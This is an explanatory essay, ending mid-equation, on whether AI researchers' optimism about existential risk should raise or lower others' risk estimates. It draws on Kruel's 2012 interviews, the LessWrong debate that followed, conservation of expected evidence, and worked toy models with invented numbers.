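# Does expert optimism about AI risk lower or raise estimates of existential risk?

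## The 2012 exchange that posed the question

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much of this risk comes from their field. Expert optimism is an AI researcher's stated view that the existential risk from AI is low.

In 2012, after the blogger Alexander Kruel published three researchers' answers to a short questionnaire, readers of the web forum LessWrong argued over whether expert optimism about AI should lower or raise estimates of the risk. Most people would find such optimism reassuring, as they would an engineer's opinion that a bridge is sound. But the engineer's opinion doesn't change how strong the bridge is, whereas AI is still being built, and AI researchers are among the people who would have to notice a danger and guard against it,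 which they may not do if they see no danger.

### Kruel's questions and the first answers

Kruel had begun writing to researchers in 2011 to find out how academics saw the risks from AI. In his email, he addressed each recipient as a noted expert, explained that he was neither a journalist nor an academic, and asked permission to publish the replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the email; XiXiDu was Kruel's username.

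One of his questions asked for the probability of human extinction from "badly done AI". Pat Hayes, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin, a professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, put it at 0.1%. Brandon Rohrer, a mechanical engineer by training who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, put it below 1%, but added that his answers were wild guesses he could not defend scientifically.

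Kruel's question was conditional, which affects how to read the numbers. He asked how likely extinction would be *if* somebody built badly done AI. By this he meant an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the breadth of human abilities) that can modify itself and that nobody has proved to be non-dangerous. This definition is wide enough to include a carefully engineered system that lacks a proof of safety.

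The chance that humanity dies out in this way is the chance that someone builds such a system multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if built. Suppose a researcher thinks the system would have a 10% chance of killing everyone but only a 1% chance of ever being built, because people will surely be more careful than that. The product is one in a thousand, the same as Finin's figure but for different reasons. Kruel's respondents could not base their optimism on people's caution, because he had asked them what would happen without a proof of safety.

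They revealed their views on precaution in their other answers. Precaution here means action that lowers the chance of catastrophe, such as safety research, testing, delay or regulation.

| | Rohrer | Finin | Hayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, given badly done AI | under 1% | 0.001 | zero |
| Human-level AI makes itself vastly superhuman within five years | under 1% | 0.01 | zero |
| Should work on provably friendly AI come before AGI? | no more money needed | no | no |
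| Awareness of AI risk, against the ideal level | high | about right | perceived risk far exceeds actual risk |

So the three thought the danger was small and that it was already getting enough attention, or too much, in 2012, when very few people worked on it. Rohrer named evolved viruses and bacteria as the existential risk that concerned him most, and Hayes was more worried about global warming.

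Kruel printed eleven more replies without names, most of them refusals. A roboticist did not want to speculate about the future. Another person's company had changed hands, and the new employer's policies did not allow them to take part. A third felt too ill-informed to express a firm opinion in public but might be "more forthcoming" in a bar. A few gave partial answers. One doubted that a human-level machine would be much more successful at making itself smarter than the many humans who had already tried, and another thought that the field was at an impasse until a Newton or an Einstein arrived. All the probabilities of extinction therefore came from three of the fourteen people, and most of the other replies don't show whether their writers were more worried than Hayes or equally unworried.

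### Good news or bad news?

One reader found the round a little depressing. Another asked why, since the researchers thought things would be fine. The second reader considered this great news and a reason to raise one's estimate that humanity would survive the next century.

A third commenter argued that somebody who already has reason to believe things will *not* be fine may be right to lower their estimate of survival in response to the researchers' optimism, because people who are unaware of a threat, or deny it, are less likely to act to prevent it. The commenter added that if these researchers were as relevant as Kruel's choice of them implied, their belief that all was well was itself an existential risk.

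Both readers were arguing about a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim (here, that humanity survives), but they had different effects of expert optimism in mind. The cheerful reader relied on the *evidential effect*. The researchers presumably know something about AI, so their view is evidence about the underlying danger, meaning how hazardous AI would be if nobody took special care. The gloomy commenter relied on the *causal effect*, in which the researchers' view changes what people do and therefore changes the risk itself. In the terms of Kruel's question, the evidential effect bears on how deadly a carelessly built system would be, and the causal effect bears on how likely anyone is to build one carelessly. Both effects can operate at once, with the first raising the credence in survival and the second lowering it.

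A fourth participant objected that the gloomy reading seemed to violate conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that a person's present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible later credences. The participant argued that someone could be depressed to hear that everyone was going to die or, less plausibly, that everything would be fine, but not by both. The third commenter replied that there was no violation because only the reassuring answer was bad news, and that hearing the researchers acknowledge more risk would have been slightly encouraging. Neither commenter worked through any numbers.

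The gloomy reading applied only to people who already expected trouble, and only if the three researchers mattered. The commenter did not believe they did, since they worked on narrow AI (systems for particular tasks) and had, in the commenter's opinion, little authority on AGI. Kruel replied that nobody can know in advance who will have the insight that leads to a dangerous advance, and that his respondents had students, coworkers and friends. He added that writing to researchers made sure they had heard of the risks, and that one professor had told him he would now look into them. The commenter agreed that writing widely was valuable but still gave the researchers' views little weight. In the commenter's view, Hayes's answer called for only a small rise in the estimated risk, though the same answer from a respected AGI researcher would have been far scarier.

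In that last remark, the commenter considered influence but not knowledge. A respected AGI researcher has more influence over precaution than Hayes had, so complacency in such a person is more worrying. But the same researcher presumably also understands AGI better, which makes the reassurance more believable.

A reader further down the page gave a counterexample to the gloomy interpretation, though without presenting it as one. This reader was not very afraid of the people Kruel had interviewed and was more afraid of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. In the reader's description, Legg ranked AI as the greatest existential risk and still cheered on technical progress towards AGI. If that description was fair, belief in the danger does not reliably produce caution, as the causal effect requires. Where researchers who fear AI build the same systems at the same speed as researchers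 who don't, their opinions make little difference to the outcome, and only the evidential effect remains.

### Readers who were reassured, or nearly

Some of Kruel's readers did take comfort. One reported a lower confidence that dangerous AI would ever come into existence. Another wrote of almost having believed the researchers, if only they had not used such low probabilities. When someone replied that Hayes had plainly missed the point on a few questions whatever his numbers, this reader agreed, and admitted that better-hidden mistakes would have been more persuasive. A more moderate set of answers might therefore have reassured people more than "zero" did. (One participant suggested that Hayes meant "zero" as shorthand for a very small probability. Another answered that the size of a tiny probability can matter a great deal when the stakes are enormous.)

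Readers objected more to Hayes's reasons than to his number. He saw no ground for supposing that a manufactured system would have any emotional stance towards people, friendly or hostile, and he asked readers to imagine an "unworldly boffin" who answers questions and wants nothing else. Several readers thought this reasoning supported the opposite conclusion. They argued that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it has a wrong goal and enough power, and that one whose sole aim is to answer a hard question has a motive to acquire more computing power. Someone else defended Hayes, arguing that one can build a powerful question-answering program with no tendency to modify itself or to interfere with the world. These readers had begun to check Hayes's argument instead of treating his opinion as evidence. An expert's opinion carries less weight for a reader who can do that.

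Another commenter proposed asking each expert about certain formal theories of ideal AI, to find out whether ignorance explained their optimism. These included Solomonoff induction (a method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis) and AIXI (a theoretical agent built on that method). An expert might see no route to self-improving machines only because they had never met these ideas, and their optimism would then be poor evidence that no route exists. Hayes later answered this question by email. Unfamiliarity did not explain his optimism, since he knew the theories but did not consider them directly relevant to actual AI practice. He also suspected that "general AI" existed as a separate field only because most experts in actual AI found the more dystopian predictions implausible.

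Both sides cited historical examples. One reader said that nearly all physicists in 1930 dismissed the atomic bomb, including Ernest Rutherford, who had split the atom. Kruel countered with Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who had been far too optimistic about deriving all of mathematics from a fixed set of axioms. The two examples show that experts can err in either direction, which nobody had disputed, but not how often they do.

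### The rest of the series

Kruel went on to interview many more people. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, counts 37 and concludes that most appear to have found extinction from human-level AI implausible. Paul Cohen's answer was "near zero" and Peter Gacs's near 1%. J. Storrs Hall thought extinction unlikely but conceivable, perhaps through an AI that some military had built into a doomsday device. Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to speak of a probability. Michael Dyer, by contrast, regarded the loss of human dominance as certain and thought humanity would escape extinction only if its "robot masters" chose to keep some people around. These answers come from a selection that AI Impacts describes as arbitrary, so averaging them would not make sense.

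Twenty respondents also gave full estimates of when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. So many of the optimists probably did not base their optimism on the technology being centuries away, though one interviewee answered the extinction question by saying that nothing of the kind would happen in his lifetime. Twenty-seven of Kruel's participants made predictions detailed enough for a dataset on timelines, and AI Impacts classes ten of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. It does not break down the extinction answers by group, so we can't tell whether the AGI researchers were more worried.

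The series has limits as a measure of expert opinion. It was informal and small (by comparison, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on 272 experts), and its questions changed along the way. Kruel defended the questions on the discussion page of *Interview series on risks from AI* as neutral and to the point, and noted that he had revised them twice with help from LessWrong's readers. By the final version, according to Gyrodiot, the extinction question had gained a 100-year limit. The reception may also have put some people off. Under *QA with experts on risks from AI 2*, the second round, someone who seems to have been an interviewee joked that, given the comments, it might be better not to post anything.

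A comment on the third round, *QA with experts on risks from AI 3*, is more useful than the totals because it separates three opinions that all sound optimistic. Some experts said that AI would be fine by default. Others said there was no point in trying to guarantee the absence of danger, because nobody can. Still others said that too much worry about danger would deprive the world of useful things. Only the first opinion is about how dangerous AI is. The other two are no evidence that AI is safe, and they give some reason to expect less precaution. Someone who treats all three as "the experts aren't worried" will be more reassured than these opinions justify.

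Other people did use the experts' views as reassurance. In *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines presented Kruel's interviews with Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird as having helped to dispel concerns and misconceptions about AI. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* recalls a less friendly version, in which the stock reply to concerns voiced by well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates was that no real experts in the field shared them. In both cases, AI researchers' opinions reached far more people than had heard their reasons. Opinions that spread this way could affect funding or regulation, though neither case establishes that they did.

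The argument under Kruel's post broke off with three questions open:

- Do the rules of probability allow anyone to think survival less likely after hearing an expert say that AI is safe?
- How much do AI researchers know about the underlying danger, and how far should their optimism move someone who cannot check their reasoning?
- Does expert optimism in fact reduce precaution, and by enough to outweigh whatever good news it carries?

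## What conservation of expected evidence permits

One participant in the 2012 thread objected that the gloomy reading broke a theorem of probability. The theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and let E be the event that a certain expert, when asked, answers that AI is safe. The expert either gives that answer or doesn't, so the probability of H splits into two parts:

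P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

The conditional probability P(H|E), read as "the probability of H given E", equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). So P(H and E) equals P(H|E) times P(E), and the same goes for not-E. Putting these into the first line gives the theorem:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not-E)P(not-E)

A person's present credence in catastrophe is the average of the two credences they might hold after the expert has spoken, each weighted by the chance that they will end up holding it.

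Eliezer Yudkowsky named the theorem in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), but the mathematics is older. Textbooks call it the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations. It follows from the axioms of probability, and it applies to anyone who responds to evidence by adopting the matching conditional probability.

### When every answer proves guilt

Yudkowsky illustrated the theorem with the witch trials. In 1631 Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how the accusers reasoned. They considered a woman guilty if she had led a wicked life, and also if she had led a good one, because witches try to look virtuous. They took both fear and calm in prison as proof of guilt. If she ran away they considered her guilty, and if she stayed, they said the devil had stopped her from running.

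Suppose a judge thinks an accused woman is 50% likely to be guilty and as likely to flee as to stay. If her fleeing would raise his estimate of her guilt to 70%, her staying must lower it to 30%. If he would raise his estimate to 70% either way, it should already be 70%.

Spee had heard many confessions, so he knew every branch of this reasoning. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one branch, which might have sounded sensible. Likewise, when someone calls one expert's optimism bad news, we can't tell from that alone whether they would have called pessimism bad news too.

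Another of Yudkowsky's examples is closer to the dispute about AI. Some people took the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as evidence of a Fifth Column, a hidden group of saboteurs. That argument implies that an act of sabotage would have been evidence against a Fifth Column, which is hard to believe. By the same rule, anyone who treats an expert's calm as a sign of danger has to treat at least some other response as a sign of safety, as the gloomy commenter of 2012 was willing to do.

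### The balance fixes no direction

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay rearranges the equation so that it describes changes of credence:

0 = [P(H|E) − P(H)]P(E) + [P(H|not-E) − P(H)]P(not-E)

Each square bracket holds the change in the estimate that one outcome would cause. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes must cancel, so a likely small change in one direction is balanced by an unlikely large change in the other. But the equation does not determine which outcome raises the estimate and which lowers it.

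Take two people who both put the risk at 15%. Both think the expert is 80% likely to be optimistic and 20% likely to be worried. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.)

| | Risk after an optimistic answer (80%) | Risk after a worried answer (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reassured by optimism | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| Person alarmed by optimism | 17% | 7% | 15% |

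Both people obey the theorem. Expert optimism lowers the alarmed person's estimate of the chance of survival from 85% to 83%. The theorem permits this because a worried answer would have raised the estimate to 93%.

They differ over the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The table implies that the alarmed person thinks the expert would be optimistic with probability 91% if catastrophe is coming and 78% if it isn't, a ratio of about 1.16. The reassured person's probabilities are 69% and 82%, a ratio of about 0.85. The alarmed person might believe that complacent experts take fewer precautions. That is a claim about AI researchers, and probability theory can neither support nor refute it.

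### More than two answers

Kruel asked the expert for a probability, which can fall anywhere between zero and one. The objector's "not both" would be right if the expert could only predict doom or promise safety.

A listener might expect one of three answers from an expert. An optimistic expert thinks AI is safe, a worried one thinks it is dangerous and that people should take precautions, and a fatalistic one thinks it is dangerous and that nothing will help.

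| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Estimated risk afterwards | Chance × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 17% | 8.5% |
| Worried | 40% | 11% | 4.4% |
| Fatalistic | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.4% |

The listener's present estimate has to be 15.4%. Both extreme answers raise it, the optimistic one by 1.6 percentage points and the fatalistic one by 9.6. The worried answer lowers it by 4.4 points, and the listener thinks that answer is likely enough that the expected change is zero.

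The pattern is plausible. A listener might believe that people who see a danger and think they can reduce it will do more to reduce it than optimists, who see no need to act, or fatalists, who think acting is useless. Whether AI researchers behave this way is again an empirical question.

The two-outcome form of the theorem still applies if one divides the answers into "worried" and "not worried", which together cover every case. A "not worried" answer has a 60% chance and leaves an average risk of about 18.3%, while a "worried" answer leaves 11%. The weighted average is still 15.4%. The objector mistakenly treated "we're all going to die" as the negation of "everything is going to be fine", when plenty of answers lie in between. With any number of possible answers, the theorem rules out only a listener who finds at least one answer alarming and none reassuring.

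### Answers that one already expected

If a person is certain that the expert will be optimistic, P(E) is 1 and the second term of the theorem disappears. P(H|E) then equals P(H), so hearing the answer does not change the person's estimate of H.

Someone who is nearly certain of hearing optimism can change their estimate only a little when they hear it. Suppose they put the risk at 15% and are 95% sure of hearing optimism. Under conservation of expected evidence, hearing it can raise their estimate to at most 15.8% or lower it to at least 10.5%. The estimate would reach 15.8% only if a worried answer would have convinced them that no catastrophe could happen, and 10.5% only if a worried answer would have made them certain of catastrophe. If a worried answer would have lowered their estimate to a more ordinary 10%, the optimistic one raises it to about 15.3%.

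So a LessWrong reader who already believed in 2012 that most AI researchers were unconcerned had little to learn from three more of them. Such a reader could still find the replies depressing, because sadness is not a change of credence. People cry at funerals they have known about for a week. The objector spoke of which answers could depress someone, but the theorem is about probabilities, and a person may be saddened by every possible answer without breaking it. (If someone's sadness followed the expected outcome exactly, it would have to average out too, since the law of total expectation holds for any quantity with an expected value. Few people's moods are that well behaved.)

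### Silence is an outcome too

Most of the people whose replies Kruel printed without names had refused to answer his questions. Optimistic answers should be weighed against these refusals as well as against the worried answers. As the AI researcher Abram Demski explains in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), the alternative to observing something is not observing it, which is a wider category than observing its opposite.

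Demski's main example is a test for dreaming. He sometimes looks around, asks himself whether he is awake, and concludes with great confidence that he is. He almost never manages to carry out this check while dreaming, so it hardly ever returns the answer "you are asleep". Demski thinks that, for the same reason, completing the check is good evidence that he is awake. Similarly, a smoke alarm has no signal for "no fire", but its silence is mildly reassuring and its noise is informative.

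Suppose someone writing to an AI researcher has a 20% chance of getting an optimistic reply, a 5% chance of a worried reply and a 75% chance of no usable reply. The writer puts the risk at 15%, and optimism would raise this to 16% while worry would lower it to 12%. The average of the possible estimates, weighted by their chances, then equals 15% only if silence leaves the estimate at about 14.9%, so silence hardly changes it. But a writer could also find every *reply* alarming without violating conservation of expected evidence, as long as they found silence somewhat reassuring. Someone who saw only the replies would wrongly accuse that writer of reasoning like the witch-hunters.

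How much a refusal should change anyone's estimate of the risk depends on why the person refused. The correspondent whose new employer had a policy against taking part would presumably have turned Kruel down whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so that refusal isn't evidence either way. The one who might have been "more forthcoming" in a bar is harder to interpret, because people may keep quiet about unfashionable worries or about rude opinions of other people's worries.

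### Changes one can see coming

Conservation of expected evidence allows people to predict which way their opinion will probably move. Many people think it forbids this, a mistake that Demski lists first among misuses of the theorem. Somebody who is 99% sure of a universal law can be very confident that a search for a counterexample will find nothing and make them slightly surer. Their expected confidence after the search is still 99%, because there is a small chance that they will find a counterexample, which would destroy their belief.

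The theorem does limit how likely a large rise in credence is. Let a person's credence be p, and let q be the chance that it will later at least double. The average later credence is then at least q × 2p, because the remaining outcomes can't contribute less than zero. Since the average has to equal p, q can't exceed one half. By the same argument, the chance of a tenfold rise is at most 10%, and the chance of a k-fold rise is at most 1/k.

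This is Markov's inequality, and it applies to a single later date. In 1939 Jean Ville proved a stronger result, which extends the limit to the chance that the credence will *ever* double. The limit still holds because, if the person stopped updating the first time their credence doubled, their credence would still have to average p.

These limits are tightest for very confident people. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. Someone at 0.1% should be at least 99% sure of it. A credence of literally zero can never rise. The same limits apply to pessimists. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 1% chance, so they should be at least 90% sure that they will never give it 10%.

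People who are waiting for experts to worry before they take AI risk seriously may have inconsistent estimates. Suppose someone puts the risk at 0.1%, but says they would raise that to 5% if leading researchers became worried, and that there is a 20% chance of this happening. Their 0.1% estimate would make sense only if they expected researchers to remain unworried. A 20% chance of moving to 5% contributes one percentage point on its own, so their estimate should already be at least 1%, ten times what they said.

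Some foreseeable drift in an estimate is harmless. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody will build AGI by 2050, a 20% chance of catastrophe if so, and no risk otherwise. Their overall estimate for the period is 14%. If AGI arrives, as they expect, their estimate will rise to 20%, and if humanity then copes with it, the estimate will fall again. So they can say today that they will probably become more worried before they become less so. The 70% chance of a six-point rise is balanced by the 30% chance that no AGI appears and the estimate falls by 14 points.

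If the same person instead expected to feel 50% sure of catastrophe on seeing AGI up close, their present estimate of 14% would conflict with that expectation. A 70% chance of being at 50% contributes 35 percentage points to their expected later estimate. They should either raise their estimate now or explain why their later reaction would be mistaken. The second option is sometimes right, since the theorem covers only changes that come from weighing evidence. Someone who expects a film about murderous robots to frighten them doesn't have to become frightened beforehand. Likewise, someone who expects a speaker's confident manner to reassure them more than it should has no reason to lower their estimate before the talk.

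An outsider who sees a person's estimate rise slowly for years can't tell from this alone whether the person is slow to accept evidence or is responding to it properly. Checking requires a record of many forecasts, to see whether, for example, about 80% of the events the person called 80% likely happened. A person who once said 0.1% and now realizes they had hardly thought about it should give the estimate they now think is right, even if they would once have called such a change almost impossible.

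### "Almost any specific fact"

Yudkowsky later seemed to break his own rule. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a partly imaginary dialogue, he criticises attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, had estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was futile because brains and AI systems use computation so differently, and that anyone who learned in detail how either works would come to agree. After learning more about a subject, he had often realised that he could have predicted that "learning almost any specific fact would move my opinions in that same direction".

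That resembles the judge who treats both fleeing and staying put as proof of guilt, or a person who says they will become more worried whatever AI researchers say about the risk.

The natural reply is that such a person's present credence is too low. Suppose Yudkowsky had been 60% sure that the comparison was futile, and had thought that 95% of the facts he might learn would raise his credence to 90%. Even if the remaining 5% would have lowered it to zero, the average is 85.5%, so his 60% was incoherent. If the remaining 5% would have lowered it only to 50%, he should have started at 88%. He could then still expect most facts to raise his credence, but only by two points, with a small chance of a 38-point fall.

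Yudkowsky accepts this. His remark is about what he should have seen in advance, and elsewhere in the dialogue he says that if he had predicted an argument would change his mind, he would already have changed it. The 2021 passage describes how to find and repair a violation of the theorem, so it is consistent with the 2007 essay.

Yudkowsky corrects another estimate in the same way. It held that AGI would need roughly the 10^43 operations that evolution had used to produce the human brain. He argues that this number was predictably too high, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computation than blind search and seldom lose the ones they have. A cautious forecaster might instead treat the number as equally likely to be too high or too low. A forecaster who can foresee the direction of the *average* correction should make that correction at once, but there may be nothing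 to correct if only the *likeliest* correction has a foreseeable direction, as with Demski's universal law.

A sceptic can still doubt Yudkowsky's forecast that nearly every fact he learns about brains and AI will weaken the comparison, since some might show that the two are alike in the ways that matter. The theorem can't settle that. But it does give us reason to ask anyone whose worry increases with every expert opinion which answer would reassure them and, if none would, why their estimate isn't already higher.

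### When the expert gives reasons

Experts often follow an opinion with an argument, and Demski describes two opposite mistakes in handling such arguments. The first is to ignore the argument because the speaker chose it to support a conclusion they already held. By the same reasoning, one would reject a valid mathematical proof because its discoverer had never looked for a disproof. Demski admits making this mistake for some time.

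His remedy is to estimate how convincing a case the speaker could be expected to make, given that they are picking the best points for their side, and then compare the actual case with that estimate. The listener should move towards the speaker's conclusion if the case is better than expected and away from it if the case is worse, even though the argument taken alone would seem to support it. So the readers who found Hayes's argument for safety poor were entitled to become more worried if they had expected a stronger one from an expert in his position.

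It is also a mistake to assume that someone who can't give a reason must be wrong. If a good reason would have moved the listener towards the expert's view, the lack of one has to move them back somewhat, but not necessarily to where they started. Suppose a listener's estimate of the risk drops from 15% to 12% on hearing that an expert thinks AI is safe. If they think it equally likely that the expert will or won't be able to explain why, they might then go to 11% with an explanation and 13% without. The average is 12%, as the theorem requires, and even without an explanation the listener is less worried than before they heard the expert's view. Demski points out that people can have good grounds they can't put into words. He adds that listeners need not take every such claim seriously, and that doing so is safest among people who already trust each other's thinking.

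### Writing the answers down first

Yudkowsky notes that scientists write down their predictions before an experiment because a single case shows only one of the possible outcomes. A person who is about to ask an expert about AI can do the same. They list the possible responses, including a refusal to answer, with the probability of each and the risk estimate they would hold after it. Then they multiply each probability by its risk estimate, add the results, and compare the total with their present estimate.

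Somebody who puts the risk at 15% might expect an optimistic answer (50% likely) to raise their estimate to 17%, because the experts are complacent, and a worried answer (30%) to raise it to 18%, because even the experts are now afraid. Silence (20%) would leave it at 15%. Each entry sounds reasonable, but the probability-weighted average is 16.9%, when it should equal their current estimate of 15%. This person has to raise their estimate before sending the question or change at least one entry.

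A person's starting estimate should account for their plan to ask an expert. Kruel's emails prompted at least one professor to look into the risks, and someone who thinks such enquiries make the world safer may lower their estimate a little when they send one. The theorem then applies to how the reply changes that lower estimate.

Writing the answers down exposes a person who would treat any answer as bad news. It doesn't show which of the two people who put the risk at 15% is right to move up or down on hearing an optimist, because both sets of answers are consistent with conservation of expected evidence. The gloomy commenter of 2012 would probably have passed too, since he named an answer that would have encouraged him, although he did so only after the replies were in.

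## Expert opinion as evidence and as a cause of risk: a worked model

Expert optimism should lower or raise a listener's estimate of existential risk depending on how closely experts' opinions track the danger and how much safer the world becomes when experts worry. A small model can assign a number to each. The numbers here are invented, so the results illustrate how the two effects trade off and are not estimates of the real risk from AI.

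Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is dangerous, meaning it would be hazardous if nobody took special care, and a 60% chance that it is safe, meaning it would cause no catastrophe however careless people were. Experts as a group are either optimistic or worried. If AI is dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 50% when experts are optimistic, because they take weak precautions, and 20% when they are worried, because they take strong ones.

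### Poorly informed and better-informed experts

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 possible futures are dangerous and 600 are safe, and that poorly informed experts are optimistic in 60% of the dangerous futures and 80% of the safe ones. The experts are then optimistic in 240 dangerous futures and 480 safe ones. Half of those 240 end in catastrophe, so the risk after hearing optimism is 120 in 720, or 16.7%. The experts are worried in the other 160 dangerous futures and 120 safe ones. A fifth of those 160 end in catastrophe, so the risk after hearing worry is 32 in 280, or 11.4%. Before the listener hears anything, the risk is 152 in 1,000, or 15.2%.

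So optimism raises this listener's estimate of the risk. It lowers the listener's credence in the dangerous case from 40% to 33%. But optimistic experts take fewer precautions, which raises the chance of catastrophe within that case from 38% to 50%, and this second effect is larger.

Now suppose the experts are better informed, and are optimistic in only 30% of dangerous futures and 90% of safe ones. Optimistic experts then appear in 120 dangerous futures and 540 safe ones, and 60 of those 660 futures (9.1%) end in catastrophe. Worried experts appear in 280 dangerous futures and 60 safe ones, and 56 of those 340 (16.5%) end in catastrophe. The listener's initial estimate was 11.6%, so this time hearing optimism lowers it and hearing worry raises it.

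The starting estimate is also lower than it was with the poorly informed experts, because better-informed experts notice the danger more often when it exists, and in the model they act on it. Learning that AI researchers understand the problem well should therefore lower a listener's estimate of the risk, even before the listener hears what any of them think.

### When optimism raises the estimate

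Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe in the dangerous case if experts are optimistic, and *b* the chance if they are worried. The safe case contributes no catastrophes, so:

risk after optimism = a × P(dangerous | optimistic)

risk after worry = b × P(dangerous | worried)

By conservation of expected evidence, the listener's starting estimate is a weighted average of these two risks. Optimism therefore raises the estimate exactly when the first risk is greater than the second. Rearranging gives the condition:

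a / b > P(dangerous | worried) / P(dangerous | optimistic)

The left side measures how much protection worry provides, here 50/20, or 2.5. The right side is the probability of the dangerous case when experts are worried, divided by its probability when they are optimistic. For the poorly informed experts, this is 57% divided by 33%, or about 1.7, which is less than 2.5, so their optimism raises the estimate of risk. For the better-informed experts, it is 82% divided by 18%, or about 4.5, which is more than 2.5, so their optimism lowers the estimate.

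If experts know nothing about the danger, the right side is 1, and their optimism raises the risk estimate whenever worry reduces the risk at all. If worry doesn't reduce the risk, the left side is 1, and optimism lowers the estimate when it comes from anyone whose opinion is even slightly informative.

The condition also depends on how dangerous the listener initially thought AI was. The listeners in the next table all hear from the same better-informed experts and agree on how well informed those experts are.

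| Credence in the dangerous case | Risk before hearing | Risk after optimism | Risk after worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 16.5% |
| 64% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 27.6% | 43.2% | 19.9% |

The listener who starts at 95% is already nearly sure of the dangerous case, so expert optimism lowers that credence only to 86%. But optimism also means that precautions will be weak, and the listener's estimated risk jumps to 43.2%. The listener who starts at 40% is more open to AI being safe, so the same optimism lowers that listener's risk estimate. The two effects cancel for a listener who starts at about 64%.

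This result supports the gloomy commenter's 2012 claim that optimism is bad news only for people who already expect trouble. In the model, that condition is essential when experts are well informed. The commenter and the reader who called the replies "great news" could have agreed about how much the researchers knew and how much their worry would have helped, and still have been right to change their risk estimates in opposite directions.

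When experts are poorly informed, the proviso hardly matters, because their optimism raises the risk estimate of anyone whose credence in the dangerous case is above about 5%. The right side of the condition falls steadily towards 1 as a listener's credence in danger rises from zero towards certainty. So anyone sufficiently sure that AI is dangerous should raise their risk estimate when experts are optimistic, even if those experts are excellent, as long as expert worry would have led to more precaution.

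### Hearing an opinion and changing it

A listener may be glad to hear that experts are optimistic and still have reason to persuade them to be more cautious. After the better-informed experts say that AI is safe, the listener at 40% lowers their estimate of the risk to 9.1%. If someone then persuades the experts to take strong precautions, using arguments that contain no new information about the danger, the listener's credence in the dangerous case stays at 18%. The chance of catastrophe in that case falls from 50% to 20%, so the risk falls to 3.6%. If the experts had instead been worried and someone had reassured them, again without new information about the danger, the risk would have risen from 16.5% to 41%.

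The absence of ambulances on a road is a sign that nobody has crashed, but sending the ambulances away does not make the road safer. Kruel's emails revealed what researchers thought and may also have changed what some of them thought, and these two results are easy to confuse in the same way. (Strong precautions are free in the model. In practice they can delay useful products, so it does not follow that experts should be as frightened as possible.)

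The causal effect also disappears from the estimate if the listener already knows what precautions people will take. Suppose a listener has studied the safety budgets and laws, is sure that precautions will be weak whatever experts think, and still gives the dangerous case a 40% probability. That listener estimates the risk at 20%. Optimism from the poorly informed experts now lowers the estimate to 16.7%, because it is evidence of safety and the listener learns nothing new about precautions from it. Expert optimism may well have caused the weak precautions, but the estimate already includes them, so treating that optimism as a further reason to expect carelessness would count them twice.

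For the same reason, one more expert's opinion usually has a small causal effect. If a single researcher's worry would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 50% to 49%, then even a poorly informed researcher's optimism is good news unless the listener is already about 98% sure that AI is dangerous. Hayes alone could have made little difference to how carefully the world develops AI. His answer could still have been alarming if it suggested that hundreds of others thought the same.

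The model's most doubtful assumption is that worry produces precaution. If worried experts keep building nearly as fast as before, as one of Kruel's readers believed of Shane Legg, worry might lower the chance of catastrophe only from 50% to 40%. For the listener at 40%, optimism from the poorly informed experts then lowers the estimate from 18.4% to 16.7%. Their optimism raises this listener's estimate only if worry brings the chance of catastrophe below about 29%. If worry makes developers race to build a dangerous technology before somebody less careful does, *b* could exceed *a*, and optimism would then also have the causal effect of lowering the risk.

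### Forecasts that people respond to

An expert who publicly gives an opinion about AI may change what the opinion describes. Forecasters of social events have the same difficulty. If a radio station predicts heavy traffic on a bridge and enough drivers stay away, the traffic is light. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about such effects in 1936. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists predictions "which were made public" among Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences. A forecast is self-defeating if people's response makes it false, and self-fulfilling if their response makes it true.

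Most people who warn about AI hope their warnings will prompt action that keeps them from coming true. A reassuring forecast can also cause its own failure, if people hear that AI will be safe and stop doing the things that would have made it safe.

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. They allowed for the reaction in advance, and looked for a forecast that would come true given how people respond to it.

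Suppose everyone knows that AI is dangerous in the model's sense, and that precaution depends on the risk an expert announces. If the expert announces 0%, nobody takes care and the true risk is 50%. If the expert announces 50%, people take strong precautions and the true risk is 20%. In between, suppose each extra percentage point in the announcement lowers the true risk by 0.6 points:

true risk = 50% − 0.6 × announced risk

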